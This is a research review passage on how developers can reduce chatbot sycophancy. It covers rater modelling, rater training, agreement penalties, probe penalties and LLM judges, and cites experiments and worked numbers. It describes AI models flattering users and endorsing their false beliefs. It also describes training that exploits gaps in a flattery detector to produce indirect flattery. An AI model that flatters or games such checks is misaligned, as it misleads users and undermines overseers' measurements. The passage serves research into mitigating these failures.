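Checking labels a second time has the same weakness. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method, considers a case where an annotator picks a longer but incorrect answer and two further checks confirm the choice. Such agreement can occur because the label is right or because the checkers also prefer long answers. *JABER* estimates the probability of both explanations jointly and looks for a more informative check, rather than counting each confirmation as independent evidence. Two raters who both enjoy being encouraging could confirm the flattering bakery answer in the same way.

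### Reward models for individual tastes

Some reward models already estimate each rater's preferences, but for a different purpose. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns from the data to describe each answer by a set of features, such as 32 numbers. Each person has a weight for every feature, and the reward is the sum of the features, weighted for that person. To adapt to someone new, the system keeps the features and learns only the person's weights, using 10 to 90 comparisons.

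In one test, Barreto and colleagues simulated 120 raters, many with opposite tastes. An ordinary reward model predicted new raters' choices no better than chance, because the opposing preferences cancelled out. The adaptive model could still learn useful features. Every rater in the experiments was either simulated or a reward model, so real people may be harder to predict.

If one of the learned features happened to measure flattery, a person's weight on it would combine their preference for flattery with whatever flattery really adds to quality. The system is designed to predict what the person will choose, which doesn't require separating the two. It might work as a measuring tool, but it would be a poor correction for sycophancy, because a chatbot that used Ines's weights would flatter Ines more.

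*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving models a stored profile of the user was associated with more agreement, though user context did not increase sycophancy in GPT-5.1. The models received this information in the prompt and had no individual reward model, so the comparison with individual reward models is loose.

### Training on corrected labels

No published study appears to have corrected preference labels for differences between raters, trained a language model on the result and then measured its sycophancy. The experiments by Ferrara and colleagues, whose method is a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that includes the raters' bias terms during training, come closest.

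In the first experiment, 60 simulated raters judged answers signed with first names, and on average they favoured names associated with women and with Black people. After ordinary DPO, a small model that had chosen names about evenly gave a 96% probability to women's names and 99% to names associated with Black people. With the correction, these probabilities were about 55% and 60%. Across this model and a larger one, the correction removed 81 to 95% of the shift. With about 400 judgements per rater, the estimated biases correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with the true ones. The test favoured the correction, though, because the simulation followed the same equation.

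The second experiment used the real raters in MultiPref, who tended to prefer longer answers. Ordinary DPO lengthened the two models' answers by 96 and 68 tokens (words or parts of words). The correction removed about half of that increase.

In both experiments, one shared bias term worked about as well as a shared term plus a deviation for every rater. The language model doesn't receive the raters' identities, so it can learn only what they have in common, not an individual's deviation. For flattery, this suggests that estimating G well matters much more than profiling each rater.

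Despite the proof that ratings cannot identify a shared bias, Ferrara and colleagues could remove one because they had decided in advance that the attribute was a bias. They also started training from a reference model, with the bias terms at zero. In practice, the shared preference then went into the bias term, and the trained model's use of the attribute stayed fairly close to that of the reference model, which in effect served as the baseline.

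For sycophancy, this anchor would return a model to roughly its level before preference training, which may not be a large improvement. On a test of echoing users' opinions, Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo 3's score by 8.0 points, DPO added 2.2, and the later stage of practice on checkable problems added another 11.7. Even a perfect correction of the DPO stage would therefore have removed only about 2 points. The correction would help more in a model whose preference training contributes more.

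A direct test would train three copies of a model from the same starting point, one on raw labels, one on labels corrected for individual differences, and one on labels also corrected for G using anchors. If the raters had supplied similar numbers of labels, the first two copies should be about equally sycophantic. A large difference between them would mean that this model of the raters is incomplete.

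## Other ways to reduce the bias, compared

A statistical model of the raters corrects judgements after people have made them. A developer could also collect better judgements, change what the reward model learns from them, or replace the human raters. Some of these methods can reduce a preference for flattery that every rater shares, which a rater model can do only with anchor items.

### Training the raters

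Employers have long trained managers to rate more accurately. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, covers four kinds of training, two of which matter most here. Rater error training teaches people to recognise and avoid errors such as leniency and halo. Frame-of-reference training gives them a standard for each quality they will judge.

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 because rater error training had produced inconsistent results, according to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024). The results may have been inconsistent because a rater warned about leniency can lower every score, including the accurate ones.

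For chatbot answers, a frame-of-reference session might show raters several replies to the bakery question, with experts' scores and reasons. The raters would then score new replies and compare their scores with the experts'. A rater who gave the flattering reply a 7 would learn why the experts gave it a 5.

This kind of training works fairly well in appraisal. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined more than four times as many studies as the 1994 review and found that the training improved accuracy. One of the two measures that improved most was differential accuracy, which is how closely a rater's scores for a given quality track the true differences between people.

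Differential accuracy is a correlation, so uniform leniency doesn't affect it. In the earlier table of four answers, Ruth's scores have a correlation of 1.0 with the warranted scores, although each is a point too high. Ines's have a correlation of 0.8 because she overrates flattery. The training therefore seems to help most with ranking errors, which pairwise comparisons don't remove.

Rater training does not always work. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already agree on what a good knot looks like, which would leave training little to add. People rating AI responses probably agree less about how much praise a business plan deserves, so training could still help them.

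Because the standard comes from experts outside the panel, rater training can shift all the raters at once and so reduce a preference for flattery that they share. It will also pass on any preference for flattery that the experts have.

### Making raters justify their choices

A developer can also make raters explain their judgements to someone. Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of rater accountability on the accuracy and the favorability*, tested this on 247 students, who watched videos of four simulated subordinates and rated them. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the mix of good and bad incidents. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing rated more accurately.

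The same experiment shows how accountability can backfire. The researchers told some students that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low. Among these students, those who were accountable gave higher ratings than the others. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) describes earlier research by Philip Tetlock that fits this result. It found that people move towards their audience's view when they know it, and think more carefully when they don't.

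The effect of requiring justifications therefore depends on who reads them. A reviewer whose opinion of the answers is unknown to raters should encourage them to think carefully, but a user who is proud of the bakery plan would encourage them to flatter. A vendor that checks raters against the majority vote makes them accountable to one another, which could strengthen a preference most of them share.

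Anonymity does not guarantee honesty. *Accountability and accuracy in subordinates’ ratings of their supervisors’ performance* (Doyle and Goffin, 2018) compared anonymous ratings with ratings for which people answered to a consultant or were identified to the supervisor. Both kinds of accountability generally produced more accurate ratings than anonymity, though some of the differences were not significant. The improvement among raters identified to their supervisor seems to count against the theory that fear of conflict is the main problem.

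Bharadwaj and colleagues required a written justification for every choice in their experiment on flattery, and the majority still chose the flattering answer about half the time. The experiment had no comparison group without justifications, so we can't tell whether raters would have chosen flattery more often without the requirement.

### Hiding the user's opinion

A developer could hide the user's opinion from raters so that they can't defer to it. For the bakery question, the developer could delete the sentence in which the user says the bank will love the plan. This should keep the user's confidence from influencing raters the way the manager's high opinion of himself influenced them in the experiment by Randall and Sharples.

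Hiding the user's opinion from raters has practical limits. If the answer begins "You're right to be confident", the rater can guess what the user said. Some questions also make no sense without the opinion, and sometimes the opinion should affect the answer. A user who says they are about to give up may need more encouragement than one who says they are about to sign a lease.

A developer could still use the method to measure the problem. Half the raters would see the full prompt and half the edited one, with the same two answers. If 60% choose the flattering answer when they can see the user's opinion and 50% when they can't, the opinion adds about 0.4 logits to that answer's lead. The quality of the answers cancels out, so the developer can estimate this part of the shared preference without anchor items, provided that the opinion doesn't change which answer is better. No one seems to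 have published a test of this on people who rate chatbot answers.

### Choosing who rates

A developer can also have someone other than the user judge the answers. If Shapira and colleagues are right about people who rate answers to their own prompts, this would make reward models less sycophantic. The benefit depends on how common each mistaken belief is.

Suppose raters who share a false belief choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 30% of the time.

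| Share of people who hold the false belief | Agreeing answer's share if the user rates | Agreeing answer's share if strangers rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 70% | 80% | 65% |

If strangers rate the answers instead of the user, the correct answer wins for the less common belief, so training would push the model toward it. For the popular misconception, the flattering answer still wins, but by a smaller margin. Strangers also know less about what the user wanted, which matters more for a request about tone than for a question of fact.

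Raters who can check facts should help with popular misconceptions. Access to a search engine, which the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment lacked, would be a cheap improvement for many of these. Rating feedback on a business plan may require someone with experience, such as a former bank lending officer. Experts are expensive, so a developer might send them only prompts in which the user makes a doubtful claim, or use their judgements as anchors for a larger panel. Expertise will not help if a rater knows that the user is wrong but chooses the flattering answer to be kind.

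Choosing raters by their past accuracy can reduce both mistakes and kindness, but only to a limited extent. Suppose raters' log-odds of choosing a flattering answer over a correct one average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the developer knew each rater's preference exactly, keeping the half least drawn to flattery would lower the average to about 0.38. With only 25 informative pairs per rater, the developer would keep many of the wrong raters, and the average would fall only to about 0.47. Even with perfect measurement, keeping only the best tenth would lower the average to about zero, the point at which a rater is equally likely to choose either answer.

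Raters' past accuracy also has to be measured on tasks that involve flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited only people who had an approval rate of at least 99% for earlier work on the platform and had passed a test for AI tasks. These requirements probably excluded careless raters, but there is no reason to expect that they excluded raters who like flattery. Selecting raters who agree with the majority could even make the bias worse, for the same reason that holding raters accountable to the majority could.

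### Adding pairs in which flattery loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead of the raters. They took existing comparisons in which neither answer showed a particular bias, such as flattery, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. They then trained reward models to prefer the original winner to the rewritten loser. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so the new data would not differ too much from the old.

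The method worked on average across five biases (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), but not for all of them.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the human majority, average of five biases | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Gap between models' and people's rates of choosing the biased answer, average of five biases | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Disagreement on flattery | 40.6% | 44.4% |
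| Disagreement on list formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |

RewardBench scores hardly changed, so the reward models did not get worse overall. The largest improvement was for vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points.

For flattery, the reward models already chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, and the extra training moved them further away. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. The rise of 3.8 points is only about four pairs in a hundred for each model, and the human majority on these pairs was itself close to random, so the result is weak evidence of harm and no evidence of benefit.

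The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection. Flattery appears only in the losing answer, so a reward model can fit these pairs by penalising every kind word. That shortcut would be less useful if the data also included pairs in which a warm, accurate answer beats a cold, inaccurate one, or pairs in which the user is right and the agreeing answer wins.

An earlier method was to train the language model itself on made-up examples. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) recounts that Wei and colleagues paired survey questions about language research with correct answers that ignored the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on questions of that kind but did not fall on questions about politics or philosophy. New data may therefore have to cover every subject in which the developer wants to reduce sycophancy.

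### Penalising agreement in the reward

A developer can also leave the data alone and subtract a penalty from the reward. In the version that Shapira and colleagues propose, the corrected reward is

r − λA

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. The aim is to stop preference training from making the model more sycophantic, while changing as little else as possible.

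The right λ follows from the earlier result that training increases agreement when agreeing answers have a larger average multiplier than correcting ones. The penalty shrinks every agreeing answer's multiplier by a factor of e^(−βλ). To prevent an increase, e^(−βλ) × m_agree must be no larger than m_correct. The smallest penalty that achieves this is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m_agree / m_correct))

If ordinary training would not have increased agreement, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect. Otherwise, the penalty holds the model's rate of agreement exactly at its starting level. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing answers to a prompt by the same amount, so training still favours the better-written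 ones among them.

In the bakery example where 60% of raters prefer flattery, the formula gives λ = 0.4, which cancels the flattering answer's lead. Under strong training, flattery then stays at 30% instead of rising to 96%. In the example with one very persuasive agreeing answer in a hundred, the average multipliers were 82 and 20 at β = 3, so λ is ln(82/20)/3, or about 0.47. A penalty based on average rewards would have been zero in that example, because the correcting answers had the higher average.

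The penalty does not bring flattery below its starting level, so a model that was already sycophantic before preference training would stay that way. A developer could reduce flattery further by choosing a larger λ. In the bakery example, adding 0.2 to λ would reduce flattery from 30% to about 5% at β = 10, but the trained model would no longer be the closest possible to the ordinary one.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps sycophancy from rising on average, though it may still rise on some prompts.

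Either version requires judging reliably, for each training example, whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector of agreement will make errors, and that training may exploit those errors. Users often imply their views rather than state them, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement.

Small gaps in the detector can greatly increase flattery. Suppose it misses a tenth of the flattering bakery answers, perhaps those that praise the plan indirectly. Only 3% of the starting model's answers then go unpenalized, but they keep their lead of 0.4 logits. At β = 5, flattery rises from 30% to about 42%, and at β = 10 to about 74%, most of it indirect. The developer would have to check the trained model with a different detector or with human reviewers to notice this.

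### An experiment with a sycophancy probe

Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar one. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity as it processed them. The probe gives each answer a score S, positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others, and the corrected reward is R − λS.

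They chose λ so that the penalty would influence the choice of answer somewhat less than the original reward did. Across 32 answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied on average three-quarters as much as the reward. Shapira and colleagues instead use a formula that calculates the penalty from the effect it has to cancel.

In the test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 gave feedback on each of 300 poems three times, once when the user expressed no opinion, once when the user said "I really like the poem", and once when the user disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback in each of the last two cases was more positive than the feedback given when the user expressed no opinion. The positivity gap is how often liking the poem produced more positive feedback, minus how often disliking it did. A model unaffected by the user's opinion would have a gap of about zero, and a completely sycophantic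 one would have a gap of 100 points.

Papadatos and Freedman then used each reward to select the best of up to 32 answers. As the number of answers increased, the gap grew with the original reward and shrank with the penalized one. This is decent evidence that a reward model can contain a usable signal of sycophancy even when its scores favour sycophantic answers.

The experiment is narrower than the proposal, though. Selecting from 32 answers puts much less pressure on the probe than full reinforcement learning, which can find unusual answers that the probe scores wrongly. The experiment also used poems, which have no false beliefs to correct. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle, and that outside researchers can't use the method on the many leading models whose reward models are private.

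### Replacing people with models

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or from other models, which would avoid inheriting human raters' biases. A developer could write a rule that answers should not endorse false claims, then have a language model choose between answers by that rule. This works only if the model applies the rule and is not itself strongly biased toward flattery.

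Language models used as raters differ in severity, as people do. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), ten language models and two certified human raters scored 120 pieces of writing by students of Chinese. For overall scores, the models' severities ranged from −0.37 logits for ChatGPT 3.5 to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0. The two human raters were at −0.20 and −0.81, more lenient than most of the models.

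A model's severity also depended on what it was scoring. DeepSeek V3 was lenient when scoring task completion (−0.30) but severe when scoring language use (0.54). Only 30 students took part, and one of the two human raters had also prepared the models for the work. The published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), cautions against using the results to rank models.

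Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran a much larger test, with 12 models and 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. He registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below it. Yet all 12 models correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a rater by correlation alone would miss the 219-point difference between Llama and Claude.

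On the English essays, the spread in severity between models was 8 to 15 times the spread expected from the two trained people who had scored each set. Severity could also change between versions of the same model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average Portuguese score by 133 points, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A developer who scored an older chatbot's answers with one version and a newer chatbot's with the next could mistake the change of rater for a change in quality. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied.

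He also tested a correction for severity. Without it, the models' scores had a typical error of 191 points against the human reference. Subtracting each model's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced this to 160. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well reduced it to 154. Some of the remaining error was in the human scores, but much of it came from models disagreeing about particular essays, which a correction for severity cannot remove. Asking the same model several times made its scores more stable but no closer to the human ones.

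Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that models showed more halo than trained people, but they showed less when he compared the two groups on the same essays and criteria. He regards the question as unresolved. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the halo among the six cheaper models. A developer could score chatbot answers the same way, so that a pleasant tone has less influence on the accuracy score.

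Severity is an easier problem than a preference for flattery, because only severity cancels in comparisons. The three model raters that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery far more than people did. By the earlier formula, a rater who chose flattery 80% of the time, about as often as those models, would raise the share of a chatbot's answers that flatter from 30% to 63%, even with weak training (β = 1). The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, especially with explicit instructions about flattery, but developers should test that before relying on them.

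Adding copies of the same model does not reduce the bias, because they all share its preference. Different models may also share a preference. However, every model can score every answer at little cost, which gives a complete linked design. The developer can also insert as many anchor items as the budget for expert judgements allows.

### Testing for over-correction

Any of these methods can over-correct, producing a model that withholds agreement from users who are right or warmth from users who need it. A test that includes only mistaken users won't detect this.

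| Model | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 98% | 60% |
| First correction | 97% | 20% |
| Second correction | 70% | 20% |

The two corrections look equally good on false claims, but the second has made the model prone to disagreeing with users even when they are right. Testing each topic with two matched prompts, one from a user who is right and one from a user who is wrong, would show the difference.

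An agreement penalty can cause this problem if the system misclassifies a correct user as mistaken. Suppose the starting model agrees with a correct user 90% of the time, and agreement leads by 0.3 logits. At β = 10, ordinary training would raise agreement to about 99%. A mistaken penalty of 0.4 would instead lower it to about 77%.

A clearly negative positivity gap can also reveal over-correction, because it means that the model gives warmer feedback when the user dislikes the poem. But a model that was equally cold about every poem would have a gap of zero, so the developer also needs to check whether good poems still receive praise, for example by comparing the feedback with expert opinions of the poems. Similarly, a measure of excessive praise should also count answers that give less praise than the work deserves.

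The model should also still change its answers when given good reasons. A correction that reduces changes from wrong answers to right ones, as well as harmful changes, makes the model too resistant to changing its answers. For emotional conversations, raters could compare answers that give the same advice with different amounts of warmth. If the corrected model gives the same advice less warmly, the correction has removed something users may reasonably want.

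### The methods side by side

The table compares these methods with a rater model that includes a term for flattery.

| Method | Uniform leniency | Differences between raters in flattery preference | Shared preference | Main requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater model | Removes differences between raters | Removes them, given enough data | Removes it only with anchors or an assumption | Rater identities and a linked design | Halved a length bias in data from real raters; untested on flattery |
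| Frame-of-reference training | Can reduce it | Can reduce them | Can reduce it if the experts don't share it | Expert-scored examples | Positive meta-analysis in appraisal; no effect in a trial with surgeons |
| Written justification | Can reduce it | Unclear | Depends on who reads it | A reviewer with no known opinion | Better accuracy in appraisal experiments |
| Hiding the user's opinion | No effect | May reduce them | Reduces the part that the opinion causes | Prompts that make sense without the opinion | No direct test |
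| Separate raters | No effect | Little effect | Reduces mistakes that few people share | Someone other than the user | A conjecture, with mixed indirect evidence |
| Experts or fact-checking | Little effect | Reduces those due to knowledge | Reduces mistakes but not kindness | Time, sources or specialists | Crowd workers without internet access did worse on harder misconceptions |
| Selecting raters | Can reduce it | Reduces them | Reduces it somewhat | Anchors that involve flattery | No direct test |
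| Extra pairs in which flattery loses | No effect | No effect on raters | Can offset it in the reward model | Realistic rewrites, including warranted agreement | Reduced average bias, but not disagreement with people on flattery |
| Agreement penalty | No effect | No effect on raters | Can offset it in the reward | Reliable detection of agreement and false beliefs | A related penalty worked in best-of-32 selection |
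| Model raters | Replaces it with the model's severity | Replaces them with differences between models | Replaces it with the model's preference, which may be stronger | Anchors and fixed model versions | Large differences in severity; three models strongly favoured flattery |
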